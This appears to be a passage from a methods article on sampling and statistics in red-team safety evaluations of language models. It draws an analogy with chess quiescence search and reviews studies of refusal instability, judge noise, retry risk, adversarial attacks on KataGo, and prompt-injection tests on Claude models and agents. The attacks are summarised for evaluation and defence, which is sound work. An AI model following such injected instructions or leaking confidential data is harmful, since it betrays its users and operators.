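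Which leaf to search first also depends on the purpose of the search. If the aim were to estimate the average of the six leaves, we would search C2 first, because it contributes almost all of the uncertainty.

Russell and Wefald's rule can also undervalue searches that are useful only in combination, because their program keeps the calculation manageable by valuing each step as if it were the last. Suppose C1 were also uncertain and further search would return either −16 or 8. Searching C1 or C2 alone could not change White's choice, so the program would value each search at zero. But if both scores rose, which would happen a quarter of the time, C would be worth 8 and White would gain five points. The two searches together are therefore worth 1.25 points on average, more than the search of B1.

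Russell and Wefald acknowledged that the assumption does not always hold. Their program still soundly beat an alpha-beta program at Othello while expanding significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same evaluation function, so the advantage came from choosing which positions to search.

The selection formulas in Monte Carlo tree search come from methods for dividing pulls among slot machines, where every pull of a bad machine costs money. In a tree search, a visit to a bad move uses only computing time, and only the quality of the final choice matters. This is an argument for exploring more near the root than these formulas would.

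### Confident errors in Go programs

All these rules depend on the program's own estimates, which can be stable but wrong. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this by training programs solely to beat KataGo, looking for a failure as a red team would.

Their adversary started with a random network and played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position and used the outputs to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. The researchers first set it against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate improved.

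The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. The researchers then added a rule against premature passing, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. They repeated the training and got a second adversary, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Training the second adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

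The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, far more search than KataGo needs to beat human professionals. More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but only to 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 at ten million, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

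KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the ring was captured. In some games it swung wildly first, so instability sometimes gave a warning. But the warning could come too late to save the ring. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's estimate stayed high even many moves after the ring was beyond saving.

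Wang and colleagues tracked the predicted chance of winning, not KataGo's estimate of its short-term error. That estimate would probably also have failed to reveal the danger, because it compares the network with searches over the next few turns, and the measured error is small if those searches repeat the network's mistake. A high conspiracy number would also offer little protection, because the same network scores every leaf and one blind spot can make all the scores wrong.

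KataGo corrects for repeated errors. It groups positions by their last two moves and the stones around the latest one, then compares the network's evaluations in each group with the results of deeper search. It subtracts 35% of the average error from the network's evaluations in that group. According to the documentation, this adds 30 to 60 Elo points. The correction can help only after the search has found the error in some position.

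The attack also steers games into positions that rarely arise otherwise, so its win rate does not measure how often KataGo errs in ordinary play. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) instead tested the program against a solver that plays perfectly and reported a success rate of 90.8%.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a later version that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further and raised its win rate to 47% at 4,096 visits.

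Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of network from the convolutional one that KataGo used. They trained new attacks on all three, with these results:

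| Repair | Attack | Visits per move by the repaired program | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special starting positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special starting positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Special starting positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from a separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
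| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The new "gift" attack induces KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. Search corrects this error more easily than the one behind the ring attacks. Search also weakened some of the ring attacks. The first attack in the table won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the research. The separate adversary in the fifth row won 4% at 4,096 visits.

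The vision transformer's losses suggest that convolutional networks are not the cause. *ResTNet* (2024) combined the two types of network and made the attack less successful, but Tseng and colleagues note that this design remained vulnerable. They consider self-play a more likely cause, because a program that trains only against itself may never explore the positions where it is weak. Their repaired programs defended well against the attacks they had trained on but failed against small variations in the shape of the ring, which human players find no harder.

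## Which parts of the rule carry over to random outputs

To apply quiescence search to prompts, a tester needs a counterpart for each part of the rule. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, so this section combines research on game search with research on evaluating language models.

| Part of the rule | In chess | In a red-team evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Thing scored | A position | A prompt's failure rate, p |
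| Test for instability | Captures or checks on the board | Mixed labels in the first few runs |
| Extension | Further moves | Further runs of the same prompt |
| Stopping condition | No captures left | A precise enough estimate, a clear decision or an empty budget |
| Way of combining scores | Minimax | Usually an average, sometimes the worst case |

The label on a single response corresponds to the static evaluation, a quick score that may mislead. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls a position "noisy" if static rules cannot estimate its value reliably. By that definition, a prompt that always passes or always fails is quiet, because one label gives its exact failure rate. A prompt is noisiest when its failure rate p is 0.5, because either label is then off by 0.5. More runs improve the estimate, much as a longer search does in chess. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM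 Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each attack several times and averaging the labels, which gives a rate instead of a yes or no.

The extension carries over less closely because each move in a chess search leads to a new position, while each new run starts again from the same prompt. Continuing the conversation after the model's reply would be closer to searching deeper, because each turn builds on the last.

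### The estimate settles but the behaviour does not

Chess has no element of chance after the players choose sides, and both players see the whole board. Shannon pointed out that every position must therefore be a win for White, a win for Black or a draw under perfect play. Nobody has a practical way to work out which, so a program's score is a guess at this fixed result.

Deeper search usually improves the guess, and *Research Re* (2024) cites several studies that link it strongly to better play. But *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes artificial games, studied in the 1980s, in which looking further ahead led to worse moves. Nau and colleagues later found the effect strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions and a coarse evaluation. The effect is uncommon in real games, though it can occur in some parts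 of chess.

A prompt has a fixed value too, but the value is a probability. The standard error √(p(1−p)/n) shows what more runs achieve for a prompt with p = 0.5:

| Runs | Standard error of the estimate | Chance that the next two responses disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 50% |

Sampling a prompt more often doesn't make its responses more stable, whereas following a chess exchange to its end removes the cause of the error, because the pieces come off the board. After 1,000 runs, the tester knows p to within about 0.03, but if p is near 0.5, they still can't predict the next response any better than by tossing a coin.

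The extra runs therefore only make the estimate of p more precise, and how much that matters depends on the tester's purpose. If the tester is checking which prompts fail more than 1 time in 100, ten runs are almost always enough to show that this prompt does, so another 990 would add almost nothing to the decision. If the tester is estimating the average of p over the whole set, the extra runs would still reduce the error a little.

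### Detecting instability costs samples

A chess program can test for instability before it searches any further, because everything that Shannon's test needs is on the board. A tester has no such direct reading of a prompt and must run it to see whether the labels differ. The chance that n runs include at least one pass and one failure is 1 − p^n − (1−p)^n:

| Failure rate | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
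|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 41% | 65% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

A short trial catches nearly all the coin-flip prompts but misses most of the others. It can also use up much of the budget. With 1,000 prompts and 6,000 responses, five trial runs per prompt leave only 1,000 responses, a sixth of the budget, to allocate adaptively. The trial runs still count towards the estimates of p.

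Mixed labels may also come from the judge, since Larsen found them even on identical texts. A chess program has no such problem identifying captures. A program modeled on KataGo's learned error estimate could predict from a prompt's text how unstable the responses will be, which would take less compute than repeated sampling. Training it would still require running many prompts repeatedly, and its predictions might not hold for a new model.

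### Captures run out and samples do not

Quiescence search can continue until a position is quiet because captures eventually run out, but a tester can keep running a prompt indefinitely. The direct counterpart would be to run a prompt until its labels stop flipping, say until five in a row agree. For a prompt with p = 0.5, this takes 31 runs on average, and the last five labels are as likely to be passes as failures. The tester would then record the prompt as settled, and in half of cases as safe, even though it still fails on half of its runs.

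Two other parts of a chess program make better models. Shannon's ceiling of about ten moves corresponds to a maximum number of runs per prompt. The alpha-beta cutoff ends a search once a more exact score could not change the choice of move. Similarly, a tester classifying prompts can stop once p is clearly on one side of the threshold. A tester who checks after every run needs a stricter standard for "clearly", because each check is another opportunity for the estimate to cross the threshold by chance.

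A tester estimating an average can set a target precision, but halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. Only the search for a single failure ends naturally, at the first failure. Because a prompt may never fail, that search also needs a maximum number of runs.

### Averages dilute errors and extremes magnify them

Minimax passes a single score up the tree, so one wrong leaf score can decide the move. An error on one unstable prompt has much less effect on an average over many prompts. If a tester records a failure rate of 0.9 for a prompt whose true rate is 0.5, the average over 200 prompts moves by only 0.002, and errors in the other direction may cancel it.

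The comparison with chess holds again when the evaluator reports the worst prompt in the set. One overestimate can then determine the published figure, and picking the highest estimate favours overestimates. Suppose 200 prompts all have p = 0.1 and the evaluator runs each one ten times. In about 92% of such evaluations, at least one prompt will fail four or more times, so the evaluator will report a worst failure rate of at least 0.4, four times the true rate.

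Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analysed this bias in beam search, a method that generates several candidate steps of reasoning and keeps those with the highest scores. If the scores contain random errors with standard deviation σ, the best score among m equally poor candidates is too high by about

σ√(2 ln m)

A single candidate's score has no such bias. In the 200-prompt example, σ is 0.095 and the formula gives a bias of 0.31. The exact bias is about 0.32.

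They then tested three small models on nearly 6,000 reasoning questions and found that picking the highest-scoring candidate helped only when the scores were accurate enough. When the models scored candidates by their own confidence in the text, widening the beam from one to four lowered Llama's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points and Mistral's by 3.9, and left Qwen's almost unchanged. With a separate scorer trained to check reasoning steps, accuracy rose by between 3.4 and 8.9 points for all three models.

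An evaluator who reports the worst prompt has reason to take extra samples from the prompts with the highest estimated failure rates, which may not be the ones whose labels flip. A prompt that failed ten times out of ten is a leading candidate even though its label never changed. The evaluator can rerun the apparent worst prompt and estimate its failure rate from the new runs alone, since they weren't used to select it.

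### Users who can try again

Retries also bring back the extremes of game search. The chance of at least one failure in k independent tries is the same as in a tester's search for a failure:

1 − (1−p)^k

For p = 0.1 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The formula therefore also matters for forecasting behavior in deployment, if users can resend a request until they get the answer they want. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the outcome as a logical "or" over the attempts, which equals the maximum of k labels, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. This corresponds to half of minimax, because the user picks the most harmful response and no opponent then picks the least harmful one.

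However, a forecast that allows for retries depends mostly on precise estimates of low failure rates, not on measuring the most unstable prompts. A prompt with p = 0.5 fails at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time, and one with p = 0.4 does so 99.4% of the time, so confusing the two hardly matters. Confusing p = 0.05 with p = 0.01 changes the forecast from 40% to 10%, and prompts with rates this low rarely flip in a short trial.

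The single-try rate and the retry rate can differ so much that comparing them is meaningless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a method that varies the sampling settings and 31% for GCG. The first method had 392 tries at each prompt, while GCG had a single response to the final version of its prompt. Even a prompt with p = 0.01 has a 98% chance of failing at least once in 392 tries.

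To separate the effect of retries from that of the settings, they ran 100 prompts on two Llama 2 models, 49 times under each of 49 settings. The average failure rate on a single try stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts that failed at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures many prompts failed less often, but more went from a failure rate of practically zero to one slightly above zero.

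Two sets of prompts can have the same average failure rate but differ widely in how many prompts fail at least once in 49 tries. If 20 of 100 prompts always fail and the other 80 never do, the average failure rate is 0.2, and 20% of the prompts fail at least once. If every prompt instead has a 0.2 chance of failing on each try, the average is the same, but practically all of them fail at least once.

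Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at temperature 2. They got at least one failing label on 83% of the requests. An earlier study, which used a different judge, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The 83% is good evidence that retries are effective at producing failing labels, but it is poor evidence of danger because many of the requests were not really harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

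### Limits of the independence assumption

The retry formula applies to one prompt at a time. Using the average failure rate of a whole set overstates the risk when failures are concentrated in a few prompts. Anthropic tested this kind of risk in Claude Fable 5.1 with an automated attacker that planted instructions in material the model would read during coding tasks. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 9.26% of all attempts succeeded. A safety filter diverted most of the requests to an older model, which answered them instead.

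If every scenario had had the same 9.26% attack success rate and the attempts had been independent, the chance of all 200 attempts failing in a given scenario would have been about 4 in a billion. All 200 failed in nine of the 40 scenarios. Successes were even more concentrated for Claude Opus 5 in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. With the model's thinking turned on, the attacker succeeded in five of 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios, and all five successes were in the same scenario.

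Estimating each prompt's rate separately tends to produce the opposite error. Feng and colleagues attacked two models with 159 HarmBench requests, trying each request 100 times. They used each observed rate in the retry formula to predict the share of requests that would fail at least once in 1,000 attempts. The predictions were too low in 11 of 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, and missed by 12 percentage points on average. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, which randomly altered the letters of the request, the formula predicted 65% and the true figure was 88%.

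The formula underestimates the risk of failure because a short test misses many rare failures. A request that fails with probability p = 0.005 has a 61% chance of showing no failures in 100 attempts. The tester then estimates p as zero and predicts that the request will never fail, although it has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts.

Feng and colleagues instead fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the results of all the requests together. Requests with no observed failures then still have some chance of failing. Under this model, if a share S of the requests survives n attempts, the share that survives a larger number N is about

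S · (n/N)^α

The fitted α is smaller when more requests have failure rates near zero. For example, if 20% of requests survive 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 8% will survive 1,000. This method reduced the average error to 1.7 points.

Both predictions still assume that repeated attempts at one request are independent. Server conditions or a change to the model could make attempts fail together. Suppose a prompt's failure rate p is 0.2 on half of all days and 0 on the others. Its average rate is 0.1, but ten tries on one day have only a 45% chance of producing at least one failure, compared with 65% if the tries were independent. If all ten tries always had the same outcome, that chance would be 10%, the same as for a single try.

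People who retry may also change what they send. Feng and colleagues tested attacks that produced a new version of the request for each attempt, so the measured rates mix repeat instability with wording instability. Rewriting a request after each refusal may raise p from one try to the next. Repeating the request in the same conversation adds the earlier refusals to the model's input, which could raise or lower p.

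Providers can also limit the number of tries. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts increase an attacker's chance of being detected. If a provider suspended an account after five tries, the chance of at least one failure at p = 0.1 would fall from 65% to 41%, unless the user opened another account.

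## Responses that change when the same prompt is run again

Moving samples to prompts whose labels flip makes sense only if the flips come from the model and the prompts matter. Larsen's repeated runs give evidence on both points. The figures below are from the October 2026 revision and differ from those in the first version.

The four models have 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered all 876 requests 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 responses. The requests had no jailbreak text added. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, classified the responses as refusals, partial answers or full compliance.

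To measure repeat instability, Larsen defined a stability index for each prompt:

stability index = responses with the most common label / all responses

One request for copyrighted content got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed (an index below 0.8). A flip requires only one label that differs from the rest. A prompt that always gets a full answer scores 1, so a high index does not mean that the model is safe.

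### How often labels flipped

On average, 24.9% of prompts flipped at least once in 20 runs, but only 6.7% to 12.0%, depending on the model, were unstable. Most prompts that flipped therefore had one to four labels that differed from the rest.

| Model | Flipped at temperature 0 (5 runs) | At 0.3 | At 0.7 | At 1.0 | Flipped in all 20 runs | Share of responses that refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
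| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 92.5% |

Averaged over the four models, the flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of responses, perhaps because the text became less coherent. A safer model can also be less stable. Qwen 3 refused most often and had the highest flip rate, while Gemma refused least often and had the lowest.

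Many of the flips were between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen merged partial answers with full compliance, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. When Larsen merged them with refusals instead, so that only full compliance counted as a failure, it fell to 11.4%, less than half the original rate.

Larsen also used Llama 3.1 8B to study how many runs a tester needs. A single response matched the most common of the 20 labels 92.5% of the time, compared with 95.1% for three responses and 97.8% for ten. A single response matched the most common of five labels 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% at temperature 1.

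These figures help classify a prompt against a failure-rate threshold only if the threshold is about one half. If each run is labeled "pass" or "fail", a prompt that fails on 40% of runs has "pass" as its most common label, and three or ten runs will usually confirm this. An evaluator whose limit is 1 failure in 100 would need to know the failure rate itself.

Larsen estimated how many tries a red-teamer needs to get full compliance. The median was two, and 69% of the prompts needed no more than five. However, the estimate covers only the 454 of 3,504 prompt-model combinations that produced full compliance at least once in 20 runs, so it leaves out most of the prompts that need many tries.

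### Flips that come from the judge

Larsen checked the judge by having a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses from two of the models. The judges agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 responses. Since most responses were refusals, the judges would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Much of the disagreement between the Haiku and Llama judges came from different standards. Haiku labeled 1,580 responses "partial" that the Llama judge labeled refusals, while the Llama judge labeled only 197 responses "partial" that Haiku labeled refusals. The choice of judge also changed the apparent instability of Llama 3.1 8B, which had a flip rate of 27.3% with Haiku and 32% with the Llama judge.

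Haiku's random errors are easiest to see when the texts it labels are identical. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text five times for 643 prompts, and Haiku gave mixed labels on only one of them (0.2%). For Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate was 5.8% (the 9 of 154 prompts mentioned earlier). Over all prompts at temperature 0, the flip rates were 5.1% for Llama and 9.2% for Qwen. If Haiku was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, judge noise could account for most of Qwen's flips but hardly any of Llama's. Larsen could not check this for the other two models. Haiku ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably added to the noise.

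Even a small judge error rate can make a model's responses look unstable over many runs. Suppose a model always refuses a request and the judge mislabels 1% of refusals at random. Five runs will produce mixed labels 5% of the time, and 20 runs 18% of the time. The latter is about the same as Gemma's flip rate in Larsen's experiment.

Larsen also recalculated the flip rate for the two models using only responses on which both judges agreed, and it fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating this drop as a measure of judge noise. The filter keeps any error that both judges made. It also removes borderline responses, which one would expect from a prompt near the boundary between refusal and compliance, and it leaves some prompts with fewer labels and so fewer chances to show a flip.

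Testers can reduce random errors by asking the judge more than once. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes having the judge label each response five times at temperature 0 and using the majority label. The gain may be small if the judge is consistent. When *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) scored the same outputs three times, the average scores for most models barely changed, although labels that flip in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

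The judge's standards can have a much larger effect, and repetition doesn't change them. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), a single judge was given 12 versions of its instructions, and the share of DeepSeek V3's responses that counted as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of this variation came from rewording the instructions without changing their structure. Changing the judge adds more variation, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found with six judges and about 350 prompts.

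### Which requests were unstable

Larsen sorted the requests into 12 categories and found very different levels of instability:

| Category | Requests | Mean stability index | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 0.568 | 89.3% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 0.822 | 20% |
| Hacking | 118 | 0.862 | 22% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0.990 | 0% |

Copyright requests also got full compliance 45.9% of the time, the highest rate of any category. Larsen suggests that the models' responses are unstable when it is unclear whether a request is harmful, and stable when safety training gives clear guidance.

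The prompts had no category labels, so Larsen assigned rough categories by keyword, and 292 prompts matched none of the keywords. Larsen does not say which model or judge the figures come from. By those figures, about 132 prompts in these four categories were unstable, which is more than the total of about 125 in the separate analysis of Llama 3.1 8B and more than any model's total with Haiku as the judge. The self-harm result is based on 15 requests, and even if the true instability rate were 18%, a sample of that size would contain no unstable requests about 5% of the time.

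Even so, the difference between copyright and the other categories is too large for these problems to explain easily, and it counts against the idea that unstable prompts are the dangerous ones. About 100 of the 132 unstable prompts are copyright requests, so a tester who gave all the extra samples to unstable prompts would use most of them on song lyrics and book passages. That might help estimate an average, because failure rates near one half produce the most chance error, but it would be a poor way to look for the most serious failures.

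On the other hand, about 26 of the unstable prompts are hacking requests, so instability is not confined to minor harms. Larsen also found that prompts with more full compliance were less stable within every model, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. Much of this correlation follows from the definition of the index, which weakens it as evidence that unstable prompts are more dangerous. When a model refuses most requests, a prompt with no compliance usually has a high stability index, and some compliance usually lowers it. The relationship would reverse among prompts that get full compliance more than half of the time.

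Instability also varied by type of content in tests of two larger models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Small changes to a request overturned more than 20% of refusals for some kinds of text, such as ransomware notes, but none for working malware (*Prompt Injection Evaluations*, 2026).

If instability depends on the request, a tester might predict it from the text before running the prompt. Larsen trained a simple classifier on features such as word length and the number of alarming words. Given one unstable and one stable prompt, it picked out the unstable one 73% of the time. Prompts with words like "bomb" and "kill" tended to be more stable, and those with several sentences less stable. Some of this success may come from recognising copyright requests, which are worded differently from the rest.

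### How the definition of failure changes the result

Broadwater used fewer prompts than Larsen, five from each of 18 risk categories, but ran each one 100 times at temperature 0 on four models. The results are mainly average failure rates, so they are more useful for estimating an average and forecasting behavior in deployment than for identifying which prompts get different responses when rerun.

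The definition of failure changes the comparison between models as well as the rates themselves:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

About 14% of Gemma's responses avoided harmful content but did not explicitly refuse, while about 6% of GPT-OSS's responses were gibberish. Each change in the definition therefore affected mostly one model.

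The definition of failure also affects how often labels flip. Broadwater told the judge to fail any response that didn't explicitly refuse a harmful request, even if the response was a safe or academic discussion. If a model refuses on one run and discusses the ethics of the request on the next, the label flips even though neither response is dangerous.

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) later compared a judge that used the same five labels with a human, one of the two researchers. The judge and the human agreed on pass or fail for 80% of 200 responses. The human gave the worst score to 57 of 77 responses the judge had marked as lacking a refusal, but considered six of ten responses marked as gibberish acceptable. This supports the second definition in the table over the third, though ten responses is a very small sample.

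Broadwater found that average failure rates changed little after 20 to 50 runs per prompt, although that many runs can still miss a rare failure on any one prompt.

### Flips caused by the server

Rounding differences in batched requests can change a response even at temperature 0. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether these differences also change refusals by running the same prompts at temperature 0 in batches of different sizes and comparing the labels.

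The first experiment used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Labels flipped on 0.51% of the safety tests and on 0.14% of ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, which suggested that refusals were especially fragile. Kadadekar then had a reviewer read 63 apparent flips. Only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The rest were mostly errors by the scoring software, which had counted differently worded refusals as different outcomes. The corrected flip rate was about 0.16%.

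Only one reviewer did this check, and the experiment differed from Larsen's in its models, labels and number of runs. Still, nearly three-quarters of the apparent flips were scoring errors, so testers should read some of the responses before drawing extra samples. Larsen did not have people check the labels.

The difference between safety tests and ordinary tests disappeared when Kadadekar extended the experiment to 15 models. Between 0% and 2.39% of safety labels changed, depending on the model. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81. In a third experiment, which varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards unsafe responses. That experiment found no overall effect, but it could only have detected an effect of about 4.7 percentage points or more.

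Output instability, the share of a model's responses whose text changes at all when the batch changes, was the best predictor of fragile refusals among the features Kadadekar tested. Its correlation with the safety flip rate across the 15 models was 0.909. It is easy to measure because comparing two texts requires no judge.

The result compares models, so it could help a tester decide which model needs repeated runs, but it doesn't show which prompts need more samples. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, since a model's behaviour can't change unless the text does. Scoring errors may have strengthened it further, because the 15-model experiment relied on automatic pattern matching, which could record a false flip each time a refusal was reworded.

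In the last experiment, Kadadekar reran 55 suspected flips on the same hardware. With the standard software, 22 labels changed again. With a version that does the arithmetic in the same order for every batch size, no labels or texts changed. A tester who controls the server can therefore remove this kind of instability, but the results would then apply to the public service only if it ran the same software.

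Verdicts that flip between runs can have little effect on an average. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 12% to 58% of responses were identical between runs at temperature 0, and that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts flipped. The flips nearly cancelled out, and one of the main summary measures moved by 0.01 to 0.06 across four to eight repetitions per model.

### Larger models

Larsen's and Kadadekar's results come from small models, and larger ones may behave differently. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, ran 370 harmful requests five times each on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0. No safety label changed on either model. For DeepSeek-V3, 98% of the repeated responses differed in wording, so changes in wording did not indicate unstable refusals in that model.

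Size is only one possible explanation for the contrast with Larsen's 5% to 12%. Zhou and colleagues asked only whether a response gave useful harmful content, so changes between a refusal and a partial answer often would not count. Their judge also ran at temperature 0, and they did not repeat the test at higher temperatures, where Larsen found most of the flips. Rewording the requests changed some labels, even at temperature 0.

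Responses from commercial services can also vary at settings that should remove randomness. Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, ran five hosted models ten times on eight tasks and found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. None of the models gave consistent results on every task. They measured the accuracy of answers, so we can't infer from their results how often refusals would flip.

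Newer models still fail on some runs and not on others when they work as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, had a simulated user try to get agents to break the rules of a workplace, for example by sending out confidential data. They repeated each combination of scenario and attack and counted how many produced at least one failure:

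| Model | 1 run | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 8% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 42% | 51% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest failure rate of the 13 models in the study, but ten runs still exposed more than three times as many weak points as one run. Repeated runs are therefore worthwhile for finding failures even in a strong model.

As in Anthropic's tests, the failures were concentrated. If every combination had had the same 3% chance of failure, ten independent runs would have found at least one failure in about 26% of them, instead of 11%. The simulated user chose each message in response to the agent's last one, so two runs could turn into quite different conversations. The figures therefore combine variation in the agent's responses to the same prompt with changes in what the user said.

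### What five runs can reveal

Suppose a tester runs every prompt five times and reserves the remaining samples for prompts with mixed labels. The earlier formula for mixed labels also shows how many runs a reliable screen would need:

| Failure rate | Chance of a flip in 5 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 6 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 299 |

A prompt that fails on 95% of runs is as likely to look stable as one that fails on 5%, so a tester who looks only for flips will usually not sample it again. That is harmless if the tester acts on the five failures, but not if the tester reports the prompt as safe because its results were stable.

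Five passes in a row are also weak evidence. A prompt that fails 45% of the time would produce them about 5% of the time, so they rule out only failure rates above about 45% with 95% confidence. An evaluator learns almost nothing from them about whether a prompt's failure rate is below a limit of 1 in 100.

Broadwater and Broadwater tested such a screen on 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a large public set based on laws and company policies. They ran each prompt five times at temperature 0.2, then ran it another 150 times to see what the first test had missed:

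| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate over all responses, 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate over all responses, 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the 150 runs | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

Five runs estimated the average as well as 150 did, but they missed many of the prompts that can fail. Qwen failed on 1,554 prompts in 150 runs, compared with 771 in five, and Gemma failed on 290, compared with 84. Some failures are too rare for even 150 runs to find. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), running each request 10,000 times raised the share of requests with at least one harmful response from 1.6% to 74% for Llama 3.1 8B.

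Some of the failures in the longer test may be mistakes by the judge, since false alarms add up over 150 runs. The same judge found failures on only 3.8% of Gemma's previously clean prompts, so if random errors were equally common for both models, they could explain at most 3.8 percentage points of Qwen's 16.0%. But Larsen's judge was much less consistent on Qwen's responses than on Llama's, so the error rates for Qwen and Gemma may differ.

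Gemma's overall rate of 0.63% is also far below the 19.5% that Broadwater reported for the same model under almost the same definition of failure. The newer test used a much larger set of prompts and apparently included a system message that told the model to refuse harmful requests.

Broadwater and Broadwater then tried to predict which clean prompts would fail later. They trained a classifier on the text and meaning of the prompts, using only the labels from the five-run test. For Qwen, 40.8% of the clean prompts it ranked in the top tenth failed in the longer test, about 2.5 times the overall rate. For Gemma, the top tenth failed at 1.9 times the overall rate. A simpler method, ranking prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed, did almost as well for Qwen, with its top tenth failing at 2.4 times the overall rate.

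A tester can therefore choose among prompts that have never flipped by how closely they resemble known failures. Testing only the most similar tenth would still have missed most hidden failures, finding about 25% of Qwen's and 19% of Gemma's.

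## Responses that change when the wording changes slightly

A prompt set usually contains only one wording of each request. Users will word the same request in other ways, and the model may respond to those differently. Running the original prompt more times cannot show whether it does, so to find out, a tester has to write variants and use part of the sampling budget on them.

Testers can change a prompt slightly by paraphrasing it, reordering its words, adding irrelevant context, introducing spelling mistakes, or changing formatting such as line breaks, capital letters and punctuation. Spelling mistakes are realistic, since *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) cites an estimate that over 40% of real inputs contain typing or grammatical errors.

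### Deciding whether the meaning stayed the same

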